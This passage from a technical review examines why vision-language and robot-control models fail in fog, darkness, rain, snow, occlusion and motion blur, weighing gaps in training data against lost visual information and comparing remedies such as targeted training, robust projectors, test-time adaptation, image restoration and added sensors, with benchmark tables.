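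A model that scores very low on clean images has little room to fall on degraded ones. This floor effect occurs with some models in RoboStressBench and on DriveBench's behaviour questions. On the DriveBench questions, the seven models in the table scored between 23% and 36.5% with clean images, while people scored 69.5%. Random guessing gives 23.4% on DriveLM's questions of this type.

Measuring robustness relative to a baseline can make a weak model look robust because it has less accuracy to lose, which is a floor effect. Koddenbrock and colleagues use relative corruption error, which divides the rise in a model's error by the rise in a baseline model's error. Suppose degraded images raise the baseline's error from 20% to 40% and a weak model's error from 70% to 75%. The weak model's relative corruption error is 5/20, or 0.25, so it appears four times as robust as the baseline, even though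 it gets 75% of the degraded images wrong and the baseline gets 40% wrong. Readers can spot this only if the researchers also report both original scores.

The size of a drop also depends partly on the severity the researchers choose, even when their choice is sensible for ranking models. The corruptions in Agnihotri and colleagues' study come in five levels, and the team used the third because earlier work had found the first too weak and the fifth too strong.

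*GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about video, uses a single setting for each of its 12 corruptions. It applies night, fog, rain and snow to videos from one dataset, and motion blur and seven other corruptions to videos from four different datasets. A lower score in fog than under motion blur could therefore come from differences in the videos, the questions or the settings.

Physical units make severity easier to interpret. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts fog made to stress-test a model with fog simulated from distance, density or visibility. A developer can compare "visibility of 50 metres" with a weather record and a braking distance, which is impossible with "severity 3". Even with physical units, scores may decline unevenly, as they did in SenseWeather's simulated docks.

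### What a sound test needs

To measure how much fog impairs a delivery robot's ability to stop at a red door, a developer could photograph the same streets from the same positions on clear and foggy evenings, with a sensor recording the visibility. The doors, parked cars and questions should be the same in both sets. Where fog hides the door completely, "I cannot tell" should count as the right answer.

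A blind control, which is the same test with the images removed, shows how much of each score comes from the picture. If a model scores 80% in clear weather, 65% in fog and 60% without an image, the image adds 20 points in clear weather but only 5 in fog. The model has lost three quarters of the benefit of seeing the image, though its score fell by only 15 points.

Existing tests meet these requirements to different degrees.

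| Test | Paired scenes | Blind control | Conditions | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveBench | Yes | Black images | Software | Answers |
| Gangisetty and colleagues | For software weather only | Blank images | Real and software | Answers |
| WeatherProof | Yes | None | Real | Labelled pixels |
| LIBERO-Plus | Yes | Black images | Simulated | Completed tasks |
| Low-light tests of the SO100 arm | Same 10 positions | Almost black images at 20 and 25 lux | Real | Completed tasks |

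The SO100 tests come closest. The arm failed every trial when its images were almost black, so it can't have relied on memorized movements. But the tests cover only one arm and a few simple tasks.

The developer also has to run the robot, because the error rate on single pictures does not directly determine how many deliveries fail. Suppose fog reduces the model's accuracy from 95% to 80%, and the robot takes three pictures and follows the majority. If the errors were independent, the robot would be right 99% of the time in clear weather and 90% in fog, so the extra pictures would recover much of the loss. But in steady fog the same door is hidden in all three pictures, and the errors tend to repeat. How much the extra pictures help then depends on how far the robot moves between them, and a test on stored images cannot measure that.

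## Whether missing data cause the failures

Missing data cause some of the failures, but the evidence varies by condition. Changing the training data has changed how well a robot arm works in dim light, how well a detector finds objects in snow and how well CLIP recognises drawings. No experiment seems to have varied the share of night or fog in a large corpus of image-text pairs, which would be the most direct test. For near-darkness, occlusion and fast motion, other explanations fit the results better.

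### What would show causation

To show that a lack of foggy images causes failures in fog, an experimenter would train the same model twice, on corpora of equal size that differ only in their share of foggy images. Both versions would then take the same test. Let S(q, c) be the score in condition c after training with a share q of foggy images. Suppose the model scores 90 in clear weather and 50 in fog without any foggy images, and 90 and 75 when 5% of the images show fog. Missing data then explain

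S(0.05, fog) − S(0, fog) = 75 − 50 = 25

of the original loss of 40 points. The remaining 15 points could come from information loss, or 5% could still be too few examples. If the clear-weather score had also risen by 25 points, the new images would have improved the model in general, and the result would reveal little about fog.

Such a test is hard to run on real recordings. According to *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a synthetic driving dataset, real fog comes with different light, traffic and scenes, and there is usually no fog-free picture of the same place. Adding real foggy images to a corpus therefore also adds different roads and cars.

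Four rival explanations make different predictions:

- **Information loss:** extra foggy images will not help.
- **The visual encoder's design:** a different encoder (the network that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model) will lose less in fog after training on the same data.
- **Unfamiliar questions:** practice on clear-weather questions of the same kind will raise the score in fog too.
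- **Answer habits:** the score will depend on how often the model's usual answer is right, which may be why the VLMs tested by Gangisetty and colleagues did better at night than by day.

### ObsDrive's two stages of training

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages to make ObsDrive, a driving model. They first fine-tuned it on worked answers to questions about normal weather, by day and by night. They then used reinforcement learning on questions about rain, fog, sleet and snow. In this stage, the model wrote its own answers and received a reward for correct ones in the required format. The table shows accuracy on questions about how well the camera, lidar or radar captures an object.

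| Model | Normal | Rain | Fog | Sleet | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.6% | 39.1% | 34.8% | 42.2% | 44.1% |
| After fine-tuning on normal weather | 65.4% | 60.4% | 53.5% | 38.4% | 37.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on bad weather | 68.0% | 64.7% | 65.8% | 66.7% | 63.5% |

Fine-tuning on normal weather raised the normal-weather score by 24 points but lowered the snow score by 7. Training on bad weather then added 26 points in snow and less than 3 in normal weather. We would expect this pattern if gaps in the training data cause the failures. What the model learned about visibility in normal weather did not carry over to snow, and the model improved in snow once its training data included snow.

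Missing data explain the failures in rain and fog less well. Fine-tuning on normal weather alone raised the rain score by 21 points and the fog score by 19, which is 83% of the total gain in rain and 60% of the total gain in fog. Unfamiliar questions explain the failures better, since the original model had probably had little practice with overhead maps of lidar and radar data. The gain was even larger on questions about whether a path is safe, where accuracy across all kinds of weather rose from 52.2% to 98.1% after the same fine-tuning.

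The scores for each sensor help separate the two effects. Fine-tuning on normal weather raised the radar score from 42.5% to 62.4% but the camera score only from 44.1% to 46.1%. Training on bad weather then raised the camera score to 69.6% but the radar score only to 64.5%. Snow changes a camera image much more than a radar map. The model may therefore have learned to read radar maps from the normal-weather questions, and the bad-weather questions may have helped it learn how bad weather affects camera images.

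The experiment does not establish that missing data cause the failures, because the training method changed together with the data. Reinforcement learning might have raised the snow score even with normal-weather questions. All five final scores lie between 63% and 68%, so a stronger method may have raised every score to a similar ceiling, with the lowest rising most. Separating the effects of data and method would take two more models, one trained with reinforcement learning on normal weather and one fine-tuned on bad weather. If reinforcement learning on normal weather left the snow score near 37%, the snow data would explain the improvement.

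Answer habits could also produce this pattern. If most objects are fully visible on ordinary days, fine-tuning may have taught the model to answer "fully visible", which is often wrong in snow. Training on snow could then have taught it a more suitable habit without improving its vision. Counting how often the model gives each answer in each kind of weather would help test this.

ObsDrive's gains were much smaller on other tests. On DriveBench, it beat the original Qwen model in all 20 comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 2.4 points. Its average gain was 1.1 points on images with synthetic darkness, fog, rain or snow and 0.6 points on clean images. On real rain scenes from DriveLMM-o1, another set of driving questions, ObsDrive scored 54.3% with only the camera image, slightly below the original model's 55.9%. Most of what it learned therefore seems specific to the sensors and questions in ObsDriveBench.

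### What CLIP's training data change

Experiments on CLIP show more clearly that gaps in an image-text corpus can cause failures, although the experiments concern picture styles and object types rather than weather. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the photo agency Shutterstock. They tested the models on ImageNet and four variations of it, and no source was best on all of them. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the most robustness to unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

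Mixing Flickr and LAION pairs half and half gave robustness between that of the two sources instead of combining their strengths, even when the team doubled the corpus to 30 million pairs. A developer who adds a source with plenty of fog may therefore lose some robustness to other changes.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, came closest to the ideal test. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from drawings (including paintings and clip art) and used it to extract 57 million photographs and 16 million drawings from LAION. They then replaced different numbers of photographs with drawings, keeping the corpus at 57 million pairs, and trained a new CLIP model on each mixture.

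| Training corpus | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 23% drawings | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 28% drawings | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION sample, about 8–14% drawings | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on drawings more than doubled, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. The size of the corpus and the training method stayed the same, so the drawings must have caused the gain. The random sample did almost as well with far fewer drawings, although it also contained many images that the classifier could not clearly assign to either group. The benefit of adding drawings therefore seems to level off early. Similarly, raising the share of fog images from zero to a few percent might matter much more than raising it from a few percent to a quarter.

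Adding more night photographs to the training data might help less than a similar increase in drawings. Most drawings keep the outlines that identify an object, but a night photograph can lose them.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) includes a test on sketches of objects that the models had seen in photographs. A model trained almost only on photographs scored 19.5%. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised the score to 30.1%. A model that had also trained on sketches of the tested objects scored 44.3%. The other styles therefore closed about two fifths of the gap, and closing the rest required sketches of the tested objects.

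Adding sketches of only some objects to the varied corpus slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the other objects, from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with the objects it had seen sketched. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%. Fog could cause a similar error if nearly all the foggy pictures in a corpus show cars, because a model may learn that a grey shape in fog is a car and then mistake a pedestrian for one.

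A model won't necessarily fail on conditions that are rare in its training data. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on a kind of object depends less on how often it appears in training for CLIP than for ordinary image classifiers. The link also weakened as the training datasets grew. One reason is that CLIP compares each image only with the captions in the current batch, so rare objects do not always compete with common ones. But captions seldom mention fog, so CLIP may cope less well with rare conditions than with rare objects.

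### Adding night, fog, rain and snow

No published experiment appears to have varied the share of night or fog images in a corpus of image-text pairs while keeping everything else fixed. The closest evidence for robots comes from the SO100 arm, whose success rate at 40 lux rose from 30% to 80% when its training included mixed-light demonstrations. Most of the other evidence comes from models without language.

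*Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (2019) describes adding 100,000 simulated pictures of deer to an animal classifier's training data. The added pictures were all daytime, all nighttime, or an even mix. Either kind alone improved recognition of deer in new locations by 20%, while the mix improved it by 40%. Each kind helped with images from the same time of day. The number of added pictures was the same in every case, so the difference came from what they showed.

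*See Clearer at Night* (2019) used software to turn 2,000 daytime training images into night images. After a pixel-labelling model was trained with these, its overlap score rose from 32.7% to 43.1% at night and from 52.1% to 53.0% by day. This is weaker evidence because the test had only 32 night images and another score on the same images fell from 75.7% to 68.9%.

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, trained a detector on clear images from ACDC plus real images of one other condition, then tested it on all the conditions. The table gives average precision.

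| Added training images | Tested in fog | Tested in rain | Tested at night | Tested in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 39.8 |
| Rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| Night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 37.4 |
| Snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |

ACDC has about the same number of images for each condition, so the amount of extra data hardly differs between the rows. For rain, night and snow, extra images of the same condition helped most, by 1.7 to 3.5 points over the next best choice. This supports the coverage account, though the effects are modest.

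Fog is an exception, since training on foggy images gave the worst result in fog. Shapiro and colleagues found that the kinds and sizes of objects differ between ACDC's conditions, so the rain and snow images may contain objects more like those in the foggy test images. Such differences could also have affected the other results.

The team also trained a model to label pixels, using images from all of ACDC's conditions. Its score rose from 77.0 to 82.5 in snow and from 57.8 to 62.1 at night, while its clear-weather score hardly moved from 78.6. The new data closed about a fifth of the gap between night and clear weather. Information loss may explain much of the rest, but the night scenes also differ from the clear ones, and more night images might have helped further.

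*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) reports a similar limit. Every detector tested, including one fine-tuned on automatically labelled images, scored lowest on an unlit highway. Fine-tuning helped most in direct sunlight on a residential street, so its benefits went beyond bad weather.

The effect on driving is less clear. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained a controller on recordings of rural roads on summer days and tested it in a simulator built from real drives. When they added summer nights on rural roads to the training data, success rose from 84.8% to 89.2% on city streets at night but fell from 86.2% to 80.8% on rural roads at night with animals. The largest of these changes was on city streets in daylight, where success rose from 60.6% to 70.1%. The night data may therefore have helped by adding variety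 rather than by covering night. With 100 test drives per setting, chance could also account for much of these differences.

### Altered demonstrations in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues replayed the robot's movements from the original LIBERO demonstrations in altered simulated scenes. They kept only the successful attempts, over 20,000 in all, as new demonstrations. These varied six of the seven things that their benchmark changes, all except the robot's starting pose. The settings also differed from those in the test. The last column of the table shows what share of the original failures disappeared after training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on the new data.

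| Change in the test | Success before | Success after | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% | 84% |
| Image quality, including fog and blur | 78.6% | 89.3% | 50% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 32% |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% | 30% |
| Arrangement of objects | 68.7% | 77.6% | 28% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% | 25% |
| Robot's starting pose (not varied in training) | 21.7% | 30.3% | 11% |

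The starting pose is a rough control. Its 8.6-point gain must come from the extra training in general or from skills carried over from the other changes. The gain for camera viewpoint is more than four times as large, which is strong evidence that missing viewpoints caused most of the viewpoint failures.

The result for image quality is harder to interpret. Its gain of 10.7 points is only slightly larger than the gain for the starting pose, but it removed half of the failures, compared with a ninth for the starting pose. Coverage probably contributed. However, the image quality category combines fog with motion blur and three other kinds of blur, and the paper gives no separate scores for them. All six kinds of variation were also added to the training data together, so some of the gain may come from variation in something other than image quality. Training six models, each with one kind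 of variation, would show how much each kind contributes.

### Robustness without new data

If a model becomes more robust without new training data, missing data cannot be the only obstacle. For example, DynamicVLA's timing method doubled SmolVLA's success with moving objects. StableVLA is another attempt to gain robustness without new data (see "Ways to reduce the failures").

*Hidden Hazards* (2026) tests a temporal repair that needs no training on two driving models, AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive. The test scenes from nuScenes include 1,040 at night and 186 in rain. When an artificial obstruction hid a hazard at night, the repair cut AutoVLA's collision rate from 22.9% to 19.2% and Qwen-Drive's from 13.9% to 7.0%. Without the obstruction, it made no significant difference at night or in rain. The repair could presumably draw on earlier images that still showed the hidden hazard, whereas every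 image from a night drive is dark. Because the repair worked without training, the result weakens the case that missing data cause failures with hidden objects, but not the case that they cause failures in darkness.

Better encoders also make models more robust. Mallak and Maalouf trained three types of network from scratch on the same recordings. Across unfamiliar conditions, a vision transformer averaged 57.2%, a convolutional network 40.4% and a simpler network 36.9%. Because the training data were the same, these differences of up to 20 points came from the design of the network.

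Using a ready-made encoder raised the average much further, to 84.0% with DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2. Part of this gain could come from data, because these encoders had already trained on huge image collections that may well include city streets, rain and night. The gain therefore does not show that design matters more than data. To isolate the effect of design, researchers would have to train different encoders on the same images from the start. A better encoder also does not always lose less in poor conditions. In LCLA's tests, SigLIP2 lost about as many points in very low light as the weaker CLIP.

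Missing data could still explain failures that persist as models and corpora grow. One such failure appears in RoboStressBench, where the Qwen3.6 models scored higher than the older Qwen3-VL models on the original images but lost more points once the images were edited. A larger corpus does not fill a gap if it has the same mix of images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models trained only on photographs with models trained on random LAION samples of equal size. On most tests with drawings, the photograph-only models reached about 40% of the other models' accuracy, whether the corpus had 4 million pairs or 57 million.

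The driving results also suggest that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the number of recorded drives from 5 to 14, but the 5 drives were in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets were summer drives, the gain was only 4.8 points. A model trained on a single autumn drive scored 51.5%, compared with 45.4% for the model trained on five spring drives.

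Persistent failures are better evidence against the coverage account when the corpus already contains many examples, as with partial occlusion.

### Which explanation fits which condition

| Condition | Explanation that fits best | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dim light | Missing data | The SO100 arm's success at 40 lux rose with mixed-light training |
| Near-darkness | Information loss | The same arm's images were almost black, but it succeeded with an event camera |
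| Rain and snow | Missing data, in part | Each condition's own images helped the ACDC detector most |
| Light fog | Unsettled | Light fog removes little detail, but foggy training images helped the ACDC detector least |
| Dense fog | Information loss | Almost no contrast reaches the camera |
| Partial occlusion | Missing descriptions and training signals, rather than missing pictures | Mind-VLA improved by learning the shape of the whole object |
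| Full occlusion | Information loss | The image can be the same with or without the hidden object |
| Fast motion | The model's inputs and timing, with missing data also contributing | Better timing doubled SmolVLA's success without new training |

A new experiment would be most useful for light fog. *FogDrive* has about 660 simulated scenes, each in clear weather and in three densities of fog. Researchers could keep the number of training images fixed, raise the share with fog from zero to half, and test the model on the same scenes at each density. If more foggy training images helped in light fog but not in dense fog, the results would show roughly the density at which information loss becomes the main cause of failure. To run this test on a VLM, researchers would also have to write captions or questions for the scenes.

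## Ways to reduce the failures

New training data can add conditions that were missing, but it cannot supply visual information that the camera failed to capture. For that, a robot needs another sensor, another view or an earlier image, and it has to slow down or stop if it has none of these. Cheaper remedies change the training method, the network or the image itself, and their results vary widely. In simulated bad weather and darkness, one image restorer recovered 43% of the accuracy a detector had lost, while three others made the detector less accurate than it was on the uncorrected images.

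### Recording and generating the missing data

The most direct remedy is to record demonstrations in the missing condition, which clearly helped the SO100 arm in dim light. Some conditions are easier to record than others. Researchers can dim the lights in a laboratory, but a delivery robot that spends one hour in every 200 in fog would have to run for 20,000 hours to record 100 hours of it. Sending robots to foggy places is quicker, though the recordings then also show different streets and traffic.

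Software can add fog or darkness to existing recordings at very little cost, but the resulting images may not look like what a camera would record in those conditions. That may be one reason darkening and blurring SmolVLA's training images added only about four points to its average success in real dim light.

Software also changes the picture without changing the recorded action. In the delivery robot example, the operator began to brake fifteen metres from the red door. If software adds fog that hides the door beyond six metres, the training example pairs a command to brake with a picture in which the door isn't visible. The model can't learn from such pictures when to brake, so it may learn to brake at a familiar spot instead. Question-answer data have the same problem. If a program hides a cyclist in thick fog but keeps "yes" as the answer to "Is there a cyclist?", it trains the model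 to guess.

Developers who add fog to training images can keep it thin enough that the object the driver responds to stays visible, so the recorded action still fits the image. They can also use a simulator to produce new actions along with the new images, as DynamicVLA did for fast motion. For fog, the simulated driver would have to drive more slowly and brake for the object only once it came into view.

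### Choosing which disturbances to train on

More variety in the training data does not guarantee robustness. When Guo and colleagues trained π0 on LIBERO demonstrations with randomly chosen disturbances added, its average success rate across 17 kinds of disturbance fell slightly, from 62.6% to 61.8%. Their own training method, RobustVLA, raised it to 76.6%.

RobustVLA trains the model to produce the same action for a disturbed input as for the original, and to tolerate small errors in its own actions. It also chooses which disturbance to use at each training step, by giving every disturbance i the score

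r_i + α · √(log n / n_i)

Here r_i is how much the disturbance raises the training error, n_i is how often the method has used it, n is the number of steps so far and α is a constant. The method next uses the disturbance with the highest score. Training therefore concentrates on disturbances that still cause errors but occasionally returns to the others.

| Disturbance | π0 | π0 with random disturbances in training | π0 with RobustVLA |
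|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 94.3% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 88.7% | 95.5% |
| Colour changes | 61.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
| Image noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |

The largest gains were for noise and dead pixels. Dark images also tend to be noisy, so the gain for noise may matter at night. Lighting and motion blur hardly affected π0 in this test, so there was little to improve, and the test did not include fog or rain. Most of the improvement probably comes from training on the same kinds of disturbance. External pushes were absent from training, according to the paper, and success under them rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

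Guo and colleagues also compared RobustVLA with collecting more data. They had a real robot arm pick up a bowl while they disturbed its images, lighting, instructions and motor commands. With 25 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of the disturbed trials and RobustVLA in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, π0 reached 65% and RobustVLA 95%. At least on this task, switching to RobustVLA therefore raised the success rate more than collecting four times as many ordinary demonstrations did.

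The method assumes that a disturbance never changes the right action. This is reasonable for dead pixels but wrong for dense fog, where a careful driver slows down.

### A network that filters out noise

StableVLA tries to improve robustness without new training images. In many VLAs, an image encoder turns the picture into a large set of features, which a small network called a projector passes to the language model. Fu and colleagues found signs that much of the damage from noisy images arises in the projector. They added a module that measures how features vary together across the image and weakens those that vary independently, on the assumption that features belonging to an object tend to vary together while noise does not. An ordinary projector runs in parallel to preserve the fine detail needed for a precise grasp.

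The table compares StableVLA with VLA-Adapter, which is the same size but has an ordinary projector, and with the larger π0.5. The figures are average success rates over the four LIBERO task sets, with each disturbance at its strongest setting.

| Condition | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 96.2% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Fog | 38.2% | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Snow | 56.4% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
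| Motion blur | 12.6% | 37.2% | 17.8% |

StableVLA reached about 82% success in fog without any foggy images in its robot training, so the foggy test images must have contained enough information for that success rate. Missing information therefore did not cause most of VLA-Adapter's drop in success in fog. Some of StableVLA's advantage may come from tuning, because Fu and colleagues adjusted one of its training settings separately for each task set.

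On CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot has to complete up to five tasks in a row, StableVLA completed slightly more tasks than VLA-Adapter on average across all disturbances at their strongest setting (1.51 versus 1.44). But it completed fewer in the strongest fog (0.88 versus 1.34) and the strongest snow (1.62 versus 2.73), so a developer can't assume that the module will help in bad weather on a new robot.

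Fu and colleagues tested StableVLA, π0.5 and VLA-Adapter on a real two-armed robot with image noise, blur, oil on the lens and a plastic cover over the lens. They emphasise that StableVLA lost the fewest percentage points in all four tasks, but it also started lower than π0.5, averaging 60% in clear conditions against 82.5%. Across the disturbances, StableVLA succeeded in about 44% of trials, π0.5 in 48% and VLA-Adapter in 21%. The new projector doubled the small model's success rate, but π0.5 still did better in three of the four tasks.

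### Adapting in the middle of a task

A robot that starts a task in good conditions has useful information from before a visual disturbance, including its plan. SALT, a method from Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution*, uses this plan to adjust the model while the robot works.

Suppose a vision-language-action (VLA) model plans six actions, carries out three and then makes a new plan. The three unused actions cover the same moments as the first three actions of the new plan. If the lights fail between the two plans, the unused actions come from a bright image and the new plan comes from a dark one. SALT adjusts a small set of the model's parameters to move the new plan closer to the unused actions, then computes the plan again. The unused part of this corrected plan becomes the target for the next adjustment.

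Lee and colleagues tested SALT on ten LIBERO tasks with disturbances that began partway through and lasted until the end. They used SmolVLA and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, with 200 trials for each combination of model and disturbance.

| Disturbance | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with SALT | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 63.0% | 68.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
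| Zoom blur | 29.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.5% | 58.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% |
| Fog | 46.0% | 54.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Average | 43.9% | 53.2% | 58.7% | 66.0% |

GR00T's gain in fog amounts to one extra success in 200 trials. An older method raised GR00T's average to 63.1% by selecting plans that agree with earlier ones. It achieved more than half of SALT's gain for this model without adjusting any parameters.

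SALT made almost no difference when the disturbance was present from the start, because the robot had no plan made from a clear image. It may therefore help a robot that drives into fog, but not one that sets out at night.

On a real SO-101 arm, SmolVLA's average progress through three tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved from 0.46 to 0.61 under blur and fog added in software. The improvement was from 0.51 to 0.62 when the team switched off the lights or covered a camera with mesh. But no method made meaningful progress at stacking blocks with the lights off. An old plan becomes less useful as the robot moves, and precise stacking needs current images.

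Each adjustment takes five training steps, and the robot waits for them before it acts. The objects in these tests mostly stood still. With moving objects, the delay could hurt performance more than the adjustment helps.

### Cleaning the image

An image restorer is a network that turns a dark, foggy or noisy picture into a clearer one, which then goes to an unchanged VLM or VLA. One restorer can serve many models, and nobody has to retrain them. But a restorer that receives only the camera image cannot add evidence about the scene. If Y is the scene, X the camera image and Z the restored image, then

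I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anything else in Z comes from what the restorer learned in training. Restoration can still help by making an unfamiliar image look like the images in the model's own training data, which narrows a coverage gap.

Park and colleagues tested four networks that brighten and denoise images on DarkQA's dark rooms. One of them, DarkIR, improved the VLMs' accuracy at the two darkest levels but reduced it at the three milder ones, and accuracy never matched that on well-lit pictures. In mild darkness, the VLMs could still use most of the image, so changes to colour or texture were more likely to do harm. Running the enhancer only below a certain brightness would be a simple safeguard, but the right threshold may differ between cameras and models.

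Ke and colleagues compared four image restorers on SenseWeather's simulated docks and refinery. The restorers were trained on about 10,000 pairs of degraded and clear pictures from a single dock, and most of the test pictures showed places not in the training set. The table gives the results for Grounding DINO's boxes and for two of Qwen3-VL-4B's tasks.

| Image | Average precision of boxes | Identification | Presence |
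|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 30.9% | 65.8% | 74.2% |
| Restored by MAE | 11.5% | 50.5% | 68.4% |
| Restored by RealFill | 26.3% | 62.9% | 72.2% |
| Restored by Pix2Pix-Turbo | 28.4% | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| Restored by Qwen-Image-Edit | 35.7% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Clear | 42.1% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Three of the four restorers lowered the detector's score. Qwen-Image-Edit raised it from 30.9% to 35.7%, closing 43% of the gap to the clear-image score. Even this restorer slightly reduced accuracy on presence questions, perhaps because it sometimes removed real objects or drew ones that weren't there. StressDART's edits caused similar errors.

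A restored picture can look better without being more useful because most of its pixels don't matter for the task. A distant cyclist measuring 20 by 20 pixels takes up 0.15% of a 512-by-512 image. A restorer that cleans up the sky and the road but smooths the cyclist away makes the picture closer to the original on average. A slightly wrong sky colour worsens that average, but the picture can still keep the cyclist's outline. When Ke and colleagues gave Qwen-Image-Edit data from other sensors, all five detectors did better on the new pictures, but in a separate set of tests the average squared difference from the clear originals was roughly a fifth larger.

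Restoration can also help a robot act. Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, placed a Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT) in front of two VLAs. These are the success rates on ten simulated LIBERO tasks.

| Disturbance | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
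| None | 90% | 89% | 43% | 33% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Image noise | 87% | 79% | 13% | 4% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% | 11% | 15% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% | 89% | 1% | 15% |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% | 87% | 0% | 3% |

CRT restored π0.5's performance almost completely under four of the five disturbances. The paper also lists noise as a recovery, although success under noise fell from 87% to 79%. SmolVLA did worse with CRT on clean images, under noise and with the black square. On Meta-World, another simulated benchmark, CRT helped SmolVLA with all five disturbances but lowered its success on clean images from 58% to 47%. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest turning CRT on only when the system detects a problem.

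CRT learned from one successful run of each of the same ten tasks, with the same five disturbances. When the black square covered the middle of the workspace, CRT could therefore fill the gap with what usually appears there, without recovering the lost information. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it would have to invent what the square hides. CRT takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per image, fast enough for many robots, but Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues did not test it in fog or darkness or on a real robot.

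### Adding sensors

Another sensor can capture information that the camera misses, as the event camera did for the SO100 arm in near-darkness. Ke and colleagues gave their image-restoration models depth and infrared images of the same scene. The models still produced ordinary colour images, so the detectors and VLMs needed no retraining.

With Qwen-Image-Edit and both depth and infrared data, Grounding DINO's average precision rose from 35.7% to 41.1%, close to the 42.1% for clear pictures. Depth alone raised it only to 35.9% and infrared alone to 38.1%, so the two sensors complemented each other. Qwen3-VL-4B's identification score rose from 71.9% to 76.4%, slightly above its score on clear pictures.

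Restoration isn't always worthwhile, even with the extra sensors. Ke and colleagues stress that in every comparison, the same restorer did better with them than with the camera alone. But adding both sensors to RealFill raised Grounding DINO's score from 26.3% to 30.5%, still just below the 30.9% for the untouched pictures. Two of the other four detectors also did better on the untouched pictures.

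The sensors' average benefit was 7.1 percentage points in fog, 6.4 in dust and 4.3 in darkness, but only 0.9 in rain and −0.1 in snow. These averages cover both restorers, and both detection and question answering. Ke and colleagues attribute the small effects in rain and snow to the simulator, which degrades pictures only mildly in those conditions, so these figures don't show that extra sensors are useless in real snow.

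The gains in fog may be too optimistic because the paper describes no effect of weather on the depth and infrared images, whereas real fog also scatters laser pulses and much infrared light. Radar is better suited to fog because its waves, which are a few millimetres long in car radar, are far larger than the droplets. But radar gives a coarser picture, which doesn't show the words on a sign or whether a door is red or brown.

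A system with several sensors also has to decide how much to rely on each. Taparia, Ngu and colleagues (2025), in *VLC Fusion*, use a VLM to help with this. The VLM answers yes-or-no questions about the camera image, such as whether it is night or the road is wet. A small network turns the answers r into a scale γ(r) and a shift β(r) for the combined camera and lidar features F:

F′ = (1 + γ(r)) · F + β(r)

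If glare makes some camera features unreliable at night, the network can learn to give them less weight whenever the answer to "Is the scene set during nighttime?" is yes.

Taparia and colleagues trained the system on Waymo recordings made by day and by night in San Francisco. On similar recordings, its average precision for 3D boxes was 30.6%, compared with 27.1% for the best method without such questions. At dawn and dusk, which were absent from the training data, it scored 35.2%, compared with 31.0%. All the methods scored higher at dawn and dusk than by day and night, so the unfamiliar light was evidently not a hard test. Some of the candidate questions are about pedestrians and bicycles, so the VLM's answers may also have helped by giving the detector information about what was in the scene rather than how reliable each sensor was.

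They also tried the method on visible-light and mid-wave infrared cameras, with military vehicles at different distances. The gain was less than one percentage point at both familiar and new distances. This test varied distance more than weather, so it provides little evidence about infrared cameras in fog or darkness.

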